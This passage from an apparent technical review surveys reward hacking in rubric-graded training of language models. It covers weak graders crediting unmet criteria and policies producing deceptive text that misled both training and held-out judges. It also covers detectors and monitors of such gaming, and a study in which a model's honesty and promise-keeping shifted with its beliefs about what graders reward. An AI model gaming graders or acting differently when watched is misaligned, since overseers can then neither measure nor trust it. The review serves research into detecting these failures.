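| GPT-4o-mini (weak training grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
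| Panel judges individually | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

The researchers describe these panel figures as within the range of agreement between human raters on similar benchmarks. The figures support using the panel to check the weak grader, but they are less help with the strong one, which matches the experts about as well as the panel's members do. When the strong grader and the panel disagree, these figures give no good reason to assume that the panel is right. Both training graders also come from OpenAI, as does one of the panel's three judges.

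### The exploitation rate

Average scores mix what the policy could already do with what it is currently learning. The exploitation rate isolates the recent changes. At each checkpoint, 25 training steps after the last, it takes the criteria that the training grader now passes but did not pass at the previous checkpoint, and measures what weighted share of them all three panel judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

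The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts. $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the training grader has newly credited it, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the supplier memo's rubric has five criteria.

| Criterion (invented figures) | Weight | Training grader, last checkpoint | Training grader, now | Panel judges who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct total costs | 1.0 | Pass | Pass | 3 of 3 |
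| Main risk of each supplier | 0.7 | Fail | Pass | 0 of 3 |
| Reasoned recommendation | 1.0 | Fail | Pass | 1 of 3 |
| Summary table | 0.3 | Fail | Pass | 3 of 3 |
| Payment terms | 0.7 | Fail | Fail | 0 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria are the risks, the recommendation and the table, with a total weight of 2.0. The panel unanimously rejects only the risks, so the rate is 0.7/2.0, or 35%. If two rejections were enough, the recommendation would count too and the rate would be 85%.

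Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they require the panel to be unanimous. The rates are lower bounds only if the panel rarely rejects good work unanimously. Its unanimous rejections scored about 80 on the same comparison with experts, so some of them are probably wrong. Each rate is also a share of the new credits, so a high rate late in training may be based on fewer new credits than a lower rate early on.

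On 300 test prompts in each field, the rates were as follows:

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-grader runs, then, the panel was rejecting most of what the policy had newly learned to get credit for. For the larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored their answers higher overall.

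The panel's scores for the weak-grader medical run make the damage look smaller. The table below shows them alongside results from HealthBench, which was not used in training. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training grader nor a panel member, graded the HealthBench answers.

| Training step | Panel score, weak grader | HealthBench, weak grader | HealthBench, strong grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
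| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 400 | 0.365 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak grader, the HealthBench score fell after step 200, and the panel's score levelled off at about the same time. The policy still ended well above its starting point on both measures. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its HealthBench gain, but their published scores give about 19%. Training against the weak grader was therefore useful for 200 steps, after which it mostly wasted computing time and caused a modest decline. With the strong grader, the score rose until about step 350 and then held. But when the same three panel models compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers.

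### Three recurring mistakes

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which a training grader had given credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each mistake in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. Three types cover nearly everything, in similar proportions:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the grader is satisfied with some of them. A memo that must give each supplier's price and delivery time passes with prices alone.
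- **Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The answer never makes the required statement, and the grader infers it. A memo that recommends the cheapest supplier gets credit for explaining that price was the deciding factor.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The grader accepts something on the same topic. A sentence about late deliveries passes as an account of a supplier's financial risk.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same for both and barely changed during training. In other experiments, a policy found a single word that earned high scores. Here, the policy seems to have produced more answers of a kind that graders generally misread, which a developer could not fix by banning a phrase. However, GPT-5.4, the language model that sorted and explained the mistakes, had also helped identify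 them as a member of the panel.

### A signal that needs no panel

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to find the stopping point without an outside judge. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, tracks how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when it can see the rubric.

The policy first receives a question together with its rubric and writes ten answers. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each of those answers in two situations, with the rubric in view and without it. They take the logarithm of the probability of each token (a word or word fragment) and average over the answer:

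$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

For example, if the average log-probability is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. Since $e^{-0.3}$ is about 0.74, a typical token of the rubric-guided answer is 26% less likely without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. If it starts to pick up habits that raise the grader's score without meeting the criteria, $\Delta$ should level off or fall.

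Within each of the four main runs, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two quantities that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence that $\Delta$ tracks the panel's score. In every run, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop earlier. Across the three sizes of medical policy trained against the weak grader, the checkpoint with the highest $\Delta$ was at most 0.13 percentage points below the best checkpoint on the panel's score. The checkpoint chosen by the training grader was between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the best, which is also a small loss.

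The signal would be worthless if the rubric-guided answers got worse during training, since the two kinds of answer could then converge on something bad. The researchers checked this in both weak-grader runs. The panel's score for the rubric-guided medical answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 during training. The untrained model scored 0.75 when it could read the rubric, about twice the best score that training achieved without it. But $\Delta$ only measures progress towards what the rubric describes, so it can't detect a fault that the rubric leaves out.

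### Detectors tested against known answers

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so it is hard to tell whether a detector flagged it in time. Wang and colleagues designed CHERRL, the environment they used in their experiments with a bonus for self-praise, to solve this problem. The bonus could also be tied to particular words, a fixed format, or a tone of warm wishes.

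They date the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers containing the feature both exceed set thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they try 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common step. In the six runs where the policy found the bonus, the onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. It generally came sooner when the feature had appeared more often in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps, because training then reinforced the feature along with the good work.

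The researchers then gave several detectors the logs of these six runs. The detectors could see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus.

| Detector | Runs missed | Average error in dating the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built detection agent, best version | 0 of 6 | 20 steps |
| General coding agents | 0 of 6 | 33–70 steps |
| Fixed monitor, without scores | 3 of 6 | 72 steps, where detected |
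| Fixed monitor, with scores | 3 of 6 | 100 steps, where detected |

The fixed monitors read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. A closing sentence that praises the answer looks harmless in one response, and suspicious only when nearly every late response has one and the early ones don't. The detection agent compared early and late answers, proposed a shortcut, counted how often it occurred, and searched for the step where its frequency began to rise sharply. A developer whose training and held-out scores have diverged could inspect outputs in the same way.

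All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Each run also had a single planted bias with a large, consistent bonus, while real judges' biases are probably weaker and more mixed. Even with these planted biases, it was sometimes unclear when hacking began. In the run with the format bonus, estimates from the 12 pairs of thresholds ranged from step 301 to step 443.

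The Evaluator Stress Test takes a different approach, by altering the answers. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, rewrite each answer five times with a different form but the same content, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. They rewrite it five more times by paraphrasing or condensing the content while keeping the form. The judge scores all the versions, and the test compares the average drops in score:

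$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{form}}}{\Delta_{\text{form}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

Suppose an answer scores 8.0, and its average score falls to 7.4 when the form changes and to 7.8 when the content changes. These drops of 0.6 and 0.2 give a $G$ of 0.75. The researchers flag answers with $G$ above 0.6 because they consider those scores to depend more on presentation than on substance. They say $G$ lies between 0 and 1, but in one of their own examples changing the content raised the score, which makes $G$ about 1.6.

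They tested a detector that combines this measure with two others. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, and the other checks for invalid reasoning. The policies were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that wrote single answers, including summaries and replies to instructions. GPT-4 or the larger Llama acted as the training judge. Three people rated each of 1,200 cases, which makes this one of the few detection studies to use human judgment as the reference. For summaries, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth.

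Akter and colleagues report that their detector had a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged cases that people also considered gamed) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of gamed cases that it flagged). These figures match those for the best of their eight combinations of task and judge, so they can't be the average. Another table lists 71.7% and 75.2% for the full detector on all 1,200 cases, of which 205 (about 17%) were gamed. At these lower rates, the detector would find about 154 of the gamed cases and raise about 61 false alarms. It typically gave warning three checkpoints before people preferred the policy's answers less than half the time.

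The stress test looks for tricks of form. To measure what it misses, the researchers collected 150 examples each of confident falsehoods, flattery of the user's opinions and invented citations. The stress test alone caught between 11% and 18% of them, because a false claim gets the same score whether it appears in a paragraph or a bullet point. The full detector caught 71% to 75%, mainly by using the correlation with human scores.

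Akter and colleagues also used the detector to intervene during training, by penalising flagged answers, switching judges or removing data. This raised how often people preferred the policy's answers from 52.1% to 60.4%. However, the policy can learn to evade a detector that influences its reward. When the researchers used full knowledge of how the stress test works to construct answers to evade it, its precision fell to 65.9%.

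### A check on a trained agent

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) used graders from different developers to check a 9-billion-parameter Qwen agent that plays a caregiver in conversations of up to ten turns with a simulated dementia patient. A much larger Qwen model scored each conversation for the reward and checked it for dangerous behaviour, such as agreeing that the patient should take a second dose of medicine. The simulator added reward whenever the patient became less distressed or less resistant.

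Claude Opus 4.7, which supplied none of the training reward, scored the agent on 200 new scenarios. It rated the quality of care at 0.47 out of 1 before training and 0.82 after, and found safety violations in 22.4% of conversations before training and 2.1% after. To check whether the agent had only learned to score well with a Qwen judge, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 rescore 2,000 of the trained agent's conversations. The two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.91, and their scores differed by 0.05 on average.

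A high correlation between rankings is weaker evidence than Song and colleagues take it to be. If the agent had learned a trick and used it in every conversation, it could raise all the Qwen judge's scores without changing the ranking. The small difference between the scores is more reassuring, unless the same trick also raises DeepSeek's scores. The safety results are harder to interpret. The judges disagreed on only 47 conversations, or 2.4%, but that is more than the 2.1% in which Claude found a violation. Song and colleagues also report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.87 on safety, which is possible with 47 disagreements only if each judge flagged roughly one conversation in ten.

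Six caregivers and four other experts also compared 400 pairs of responses, with three votes on each pair, and generally preferred the trained agent's. The preference implied by Claude's scores matched the human majority on 81.3% of pairs and was the opposite on only 6%. This is good evidence that the final agent is better than the alternatives. But the researchers applied these checks only to finished models, so we can't see how held-out scores changed during training, and an earlier checkpoint might have been even better.

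### Costs and limits

Mahmoud and colleagues say that measuring their exploitation rate takes three judge calls per criterion at every checkpoint. Their rubrics have about 26 criteria each, so 300 prompts would need more than 23,000 calls per checkpoint. The grading instructions they publish have each judge mark all of an answer's criteria in one call, which reduces the total to 900. An agent's work would cost more to check, because each judge might have to read a long record of actions or open the files the agent produced. A developer can save money by checking less often, but would then notice a decline later.

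The study used one training run for each combination of field and grader. Its error margins account for the choice of test prompts but not for random variation between training runs, so the HealthBench peak might come at a different step in a repeat run. The contrast between weak and strong graders is more reliable because it appeared in both fields.

A more basic limit is that the panel is a substitute for human graders. The evidence that it agrees with experts comes from answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, models that nobody had trained against these graders. Agreement measured on one set of work can fall sharply on another. Wahi tuned a judge until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software repositories, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. Mahmoud and colleagues did not have experts grade answers from their own late checkpoints, where months-old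 agreement figures from another model's answers are least likely to apply.

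## When do held-out graders miss the decline too?

A held-out grader can reveal only mistakes that it doesn't share with the training grader. To see why, split the error in each score into a part common to both graders, $C$, and a part specific to each, with $Q$ again standing for quality:

$$S_{\text{train}} = Q + C + E_{\text{train}} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{held-out}} = Q + C + E_{\text{held-out}}$$

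The difference between the scores is $E_{\text{train}} - E_{\text{held-out}}$, because the quality and the common error cancel. Suppose that during training the quality of the supplier memos falls from 0.60 to 0.50 while the common error grows from 0.05 to 0.25, and the graders make no other errors. Both scores rise from 0.65 to 0.75, so comparing the two curves gives a developer no reason to stop training.

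The common error can grow because the graders apply the same incomplete rubric, or because one kind of output misleads all of them.

### The same judges with and without a rubric

The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained against their strong grader had appeared to improve. The reference panel's score rose with the training grader's, and the HealthBench score kept its gain. But the panel used the same rubrics as the training grader, so it could catch misapplied criteria but not faults that the rubrics didn't cover.

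The researchers therefore had the three panel models compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 medical prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. Individually, the three judges preferred the untrained model on 68% to 73% of prompts.

The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

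| Quality | Change after training, medical prompts | Change after training, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the medical prompts, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On HealthBench, it grew to only 1.7 times its original length. The judges were also more evenly divided there, preferring the untrained model on 57% of the prompts where both comparisons had a majority winner. The policy's HealthBench score still rose, so even rubrics written independently of this study can miss what these judges disliked.

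The instructions given to the judges without rubrics may account for part of the result. Their prompt listed the first five qualities in the table, including conciseness, and told them to pay special attention to false claims. It also defined factual correctness by the number of errors, so an answer with one or two minor errors earned a 5 and an answer with five or more earned a 1. A longer answer with the same share of false claims would therefore get a lower mark. The comparison is between a detailed rubric for each question and a short general one for all of them, and no people judged which verdict was right. Still, many patients and doctors would dislike answers that are nearly three times as long and contain more false claims.

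Training with a stronger grader reduced the decline. When GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best case, the science run with the strong grader, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons.

### Criteria that reward inclusion

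Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is the balance of the rubrics. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what a judge has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise faults, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, because an author can list what a good answer should contain but not every way it might go wrong.

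During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the policy gained 13.4 points on inclusion and lost 0.2 points on faults. If the trained policy had failed every fault criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points and still finished 9 points ahead. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can meet many of those criteria by adding a stock warning.

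The evidence for this explanation is correlational. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt from eight checkpoints, so that differences in prompt difficulty would not affect the correlations. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the correlation between meeting these criteria and the *share* of claims that were false was about zero. Meeting fault criteria was unrelated to length.

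Many things change together during training, so these correlations could arise even if the rubric's balance were not the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing the explanation directly, for example by changing the weights, adding criteria against specific faults, or updating the rubrics during training.

### Adding criteria during training

The simplest fix is to add criteria that penalise faults, but someone has to anticipate the faults. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) describe a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards any answer that says limewater turns milky, so an answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks. Nobody would think to write a criterion against that fact before seeing it.

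Their method writes new criteria as the policy changes. At each step, a second language model reads eight pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria, and removes duplicates. The training grader then scores the answers on both the old and new criteria.

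Rezaei and colleagues also prove a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training. If $g_{\text{true}}$ is the update to the policy that a complete rubric would produce and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ is the update from the actual one, then

$$\|g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}}\| \le G \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{missing}} |w_j|$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of a missing criterion, and $G$ depends on the policy but not on the rubric. Finding a missing criterion and giving it the right weight lowers the worst-case error. The bound doesn't guarantee that a criterion proposed by a language model belongs in the complete rubric.

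The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote single answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the training grader. These are the results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each answer with a reference model's:

| Training reward | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written rubrics plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
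| Human-written rubrics plus criteria added during training (two versions) | 54.0% and 55.0% | 31.5% and 30.4% |

Training on fixed human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points, but correcting for length erased the whole gain. This fits the pattern in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. Adding criteria during training raised the length-corrected win rate by 2 to 3 points over the untrained model, and a fixed list of general requirements did almost as well. The paper's headline gain of up to 8 points comes mainly from the uncorrected win rate. On GPQA-Diamond, where the right answers are known, accuracy was 36.2% with the fixed rubrics, and 37.6% and 38.1% with the two versions of the new method.

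*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to an agent. Its 8-billion-parameter policy searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long report with citations. GPT-4.1 writes the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applies them. Before training, the rubric writer reads search results for each question, so it can include facts it wouldn't otherwise have. At every training step, it also reads several of the agent's attempts and adds criteria, including negative ones for tricks it detects, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which makes the citations look more precise.

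In a 500-step test with fixed rubrics, rubrics that a model wrote without searching raised the score on a scientific literature benchmark from 73.4 to 83.2 but lowered scores on three others, including HealthBench. Rubrics written after a search produced a similar gain on the first benchmark and noticeably lowered the score on only one of the others. All the training questions were scientific, which could also explain why the gain was so narrow. In a longer run, adding criteria during training raised the average score across three benchmarks by up to 2 more points. Automatic judges scored the reports in these tests, so the results don't show whether people found them better.

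Criteria added during training can also come too late. Shao and colleagues discard any criterion on which all attempts at a task get the same score. Such a criterion would not affect training anyway. For example, if every attempt already contains a padded section on risks, a new criterion against padding cannot teach the policy to avoid it. The rubric writer has to notice a flaw while some attempts still lack it.

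A rubric written by a model may also have gaps that are hard to detect automatically. *RubricArmor* (2026) presents two cases in which a poor answer earns full marks under such a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes automatic checks on restructured rubrics, such as whether every criterion appears exactly once and all weights are positive. The paper acknowledges that these checks do not establish that the descriptions are correct or cover what matters.

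### Fitting rubrics to expert work

Another approach is to look for a rubric that ranks existing expert work above a model's. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed one section, such as the abstract or introduction, from well-regarded research papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write a replacement of about the same length. The same two models also served as judges.

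When asked only which section was better, the judges preferred the model's version to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and judge. With standard rubrics written by a model, they scored the model's version higher every time. The study assumes the published section is better, which is reasonable for good papers but won't always be true.

Removing the rubric made judges favour the untrained model in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, but it did not make them favour the experts in Li and colleagues' study. The instructions may explain the difference. Mahmoud and colleagues told judges to consider conciseness and count errors, and the trained model's answers were much longer. Li and colleagues did not tell judges which qualities to consider, and the sections being compared were similar in length.

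The standard rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. Sections gained points for repeating material from the whole paper, and the human author lost points for leaving it out. The researchers showed a third model the cases where a model's section had outscored the published one, and had it revise the instructions for writing rubrics. They told it to widen the gap in favour of the experts "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", and limited the length of the instructions so that it couldn't keep adding requirements. After several revisions, the average gap on papers set aside for validation had moved from 4.2 points in the model's favour to 2.8 in the experts' favour. The new rubrics gave more credit for selecting relevant material and keeping to the section's purpose.

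This exercise used sections from only 13 papers. As a further check, the researchers applied the fitted rubrics to human papers of different quality. Human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for high-quality papers, 0.95 for medium-quality ones and 0.37 for low-quality ones. The gap grew with the quality of the human papers, which suggests that the rubrics do measure quality. But even the low-quality papers outscored a strong model's writing, so the rubrics may also reward signs that a person wrote the text.

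A fitted rubric can be overoptimized like any other. Li and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write sections, then fitted a second set of rubrics to the faults that remained, trained the model again, and fitted a third set for evaluation only. Human-written sections score 10 on the scale below.

| Stage | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
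| After training on the first set | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first and second sets | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After the first round, the policy scored higher than the human authors on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score fell sharply on the second set and did not change on the third. A developer who had used only the first set would have reported a large success. After the second round, the policy's score on the third set also rose, matching that of Claude 5.5 Opus.

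The researchers then compared sections by the final model and the untrained model for papers they had written themselves, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the final model's by 16 to 2. This is better evidence than any of the rubric scores, although the sample is tiny and the judges had designed the method. It shows that training improved this model, but not that its sections were as good as the published ones.

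A fitted rubric doesn't help if the judge can't apply it. Even with fitted rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B, the weakest judge tested, still ranked a model's stories and encyclopedia articles above human ones. On encyclopedia articles, training raised the policy's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, and Li and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the judge that supplied the reward.

For agents, a developer can fit the rubric to recorded outcomes instead of expert writing. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues did this in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), using records of customer-service agents from τ-bench, where a check of the final database shows whether the agent succeeded. They revised a judge's rubric until its verdicts agreed better with the database, then tested it on new tasks without giving the judge access to the database. The share of failed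 attempts that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%.

That reduction amounts to three attempts. All three verdicts changed in the right direction, but if either direction were equally likely, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. Overall agreement with the database did not improve significantly, and the study did not train any policy against the new rubric. The approach is still promising for agents, because a developer can collect outcomes in a test environment and then use the fitted judge where checking outcomes would be costly or unsafe.

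### When one kind of output misleads every judge

Completing the rubric helps only if judges can tell whether an output meets it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) from Meta and Yale found a policy that learned to mislead both the training grader and the held-out grader.

The design follows Gao and colleagues' experiment with a gold reward model. Here the gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, a large language model that scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then used those judges to train three policies, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, that wrote single answers to general instructions. Finally, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

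Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, without reasoning first, and every policy trained against them ended in severe reward hacking. Most of these policies reached the training judge's maximum score of 9, while the gold-standard score rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the gold-standard model raised its agreement with that model on fixed answers from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect, but policies trained against it still hacked it. In all these runs, the held-out grader's score fell, so it detected the decline.

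Other judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring. With these judges, the gold-standard score rose together with the training score, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Judged by a comparison of the training and held-out curves, this was a clear success.

The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from one policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B. The policy had stopped doing what users asked and was producing deceptive text that led the judge to rate its responses highly. The researchers changed the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still did not detect it.

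The same outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a separate public benchmark, so it missed the decline just as the held-out judge had. Arena-Hard uses different prompts from the training set-up, and its judge, GPT-4.1 in this test, compares two answers instead of scoring one. On the creative-writing part, the policy beat the benchmark's baseline answers 89.6% of the time, which placed this small model above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%).

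The graders were less independent than they appear, because the reasoning judges had learned by imitating the gold-standard model's written reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without this imitation, the policies still hacked them, but the gold-standard score exposed it. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the gold standard on fixed answers was almost the same in both cases, at 85.9 with imitation and 85.1 without. The imitating judge had probably acquired some of the gold-standard model's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge could also exploit the gold-standard model. A developer who trains a judge on a held-out grader's reasoning may therefore no longer be able to use that grader as a check.

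GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also both come from OpenAI, so these results don't show whether the deception would work on another developer's judge. The two policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard than the others. The study shows that one kind of output can mislead several judges, but it can't establish how often this happens.

The sudden acceleration in the gold-standard score could have been a warning. When a policy improves slowly for hundreds of steps and then rapidly, it has probably found a new strategy, which a developer can identify by reading a few dozen outputs.

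### A policy that responds to what it thinks is graded

A held-out grader can also score every output correctly and still mislead if the policy behaves differently when it believes someone is grading it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

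They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

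$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{user prefers the opposite}) - \text{rate}(\text{user prefers } f,\ \text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

where the rate is how often the program uses feature $f$. If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that always sided with the user would have a negative gap. Both copies read about both styles, so a model that merely wrote more list comprehensions after reading about them would have a gap near zero.

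The researchers applied this test to several checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the documents set the grader against users or against the developer. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed near zero. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

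The late checkpoint's honesty also depended more on these beliefs than the early checkpoint's did. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then gets a task it can complete only with that tool. How often the late checkpoint kept its promise varied widely depending on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early checkpoint's behaviour varied much less. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

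Two checks support the measurement. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, the model's average gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points. On short programming tasks, models that the researchers trained to please one chosen authority showed the largest gaps in favour of that authority. Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable substitute because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without stating them, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes.

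Suppose a developer tests an agent for honesty using tasks that resemble its training tasks, with an accurate held-out grader. An agent that is honest because it believes the grader rewards honesty scores as well as one that is honest in general, but it may behave differently in ordinary use. The more closely the test resembles training, the less a good score helps distinguish the two. Training against the bad behaviour may not help, because it may change only what the agent believes the grader rewards.

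This is an inference about evaluation that the experiment did not observe directly. The researchers instilled the beliefs by fine-tuning and tested intermediate checkpoints, not the released model. They did not show that a model would recognise a particular held-out test and change its behaviour. But the trend is a reason to run some checks on tasks that resemble real use and give no sign of grading.

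### Which differences between graders matter?

A developer choosing a held-out grader can vary who made it, which rubric it uses, how it gives its verdict and what information it receives. Each choice protects against different errors.

Judges from different developers are useful when the training grader misapplies a criterion, as Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader often did. They help much less when the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel used judges from three developers, and its preference still reversed when the researchers removed the rubric. Li and colleagues similarly found that changing the rubric reversed the preference, while changing the judge altered only its size. With fitted rubrics, GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 both favoured the published sections over Muse Spark's own, by 1.79 and 1.35 points respectively on the validation papers.

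A held-out grader offers some protection if its format differs from the training judge's, but a policy can still mislead it. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama policy against a scoring judge, and it won only 39.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts. They trained another against a judge that compared pairs of answers, as Arena-Hard does, and it won 86.2%, again through deceptive output. The second judge was also larger, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The first policy had also misled the pairwise judge on creative writing.

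A grader that uses different information gives the most independent check when the policy can't control that information. In Im's customer-service study, the database showed forbidden changes that the judge had passed. Li and colleagues' story-writing experiment gives a simpler example. Training against the fitted rubric increased the policy's average sentence length from 13 to 27 words, compared with 17 for human authors. The rubric score gave no sign of a problem, since it rose from 2.8 to 8.2. When the researchers added a small program that compared features such as sentence length with the human text, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

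A developer who can use only one held-out grader should therefore prioritize one that applies different criteria and uses evidence the policy didn't write over one that merely comes from a different developer. For the supplier memos, this might be a judge with access to the suppliers' records and instructions to look for false, irrelevant or repeated material. Even this grader can't show how the agent behaves when it detects no sign of a check, unless some of the memos come from ordinary use.

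## What do held-out tasks and benchmarks catch?

A held-out grader scores the same outputs again. A developer can also test the policy on tasks or whole benchmarks that were not used in training. How much such a test reveals depends on how much it differs from the training benchmark.

### Three levels of holdout

| What the developer holds out | Failure it exposes | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
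| New tasks from the same benchmark | Memorised answers | A trick that works on every task in the benchmark, such as the stock sentence in the supplier memos |
| Hidden tests for the same task | Work fitted to the tests the agent could see | Faults that no test covers |
| A different benchmark for the same quality | Gains tied to one benchmark's format or subject | Mistakes that both benchmarks' graders make |

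Hidden tests matter most when an agent can run some of the tests while it works. The agent might write a program that stores the right answers for the visible inputs and fails on all others. Training encouraged this in Beigi and colleagues' experiment.

### When agents can see the answers

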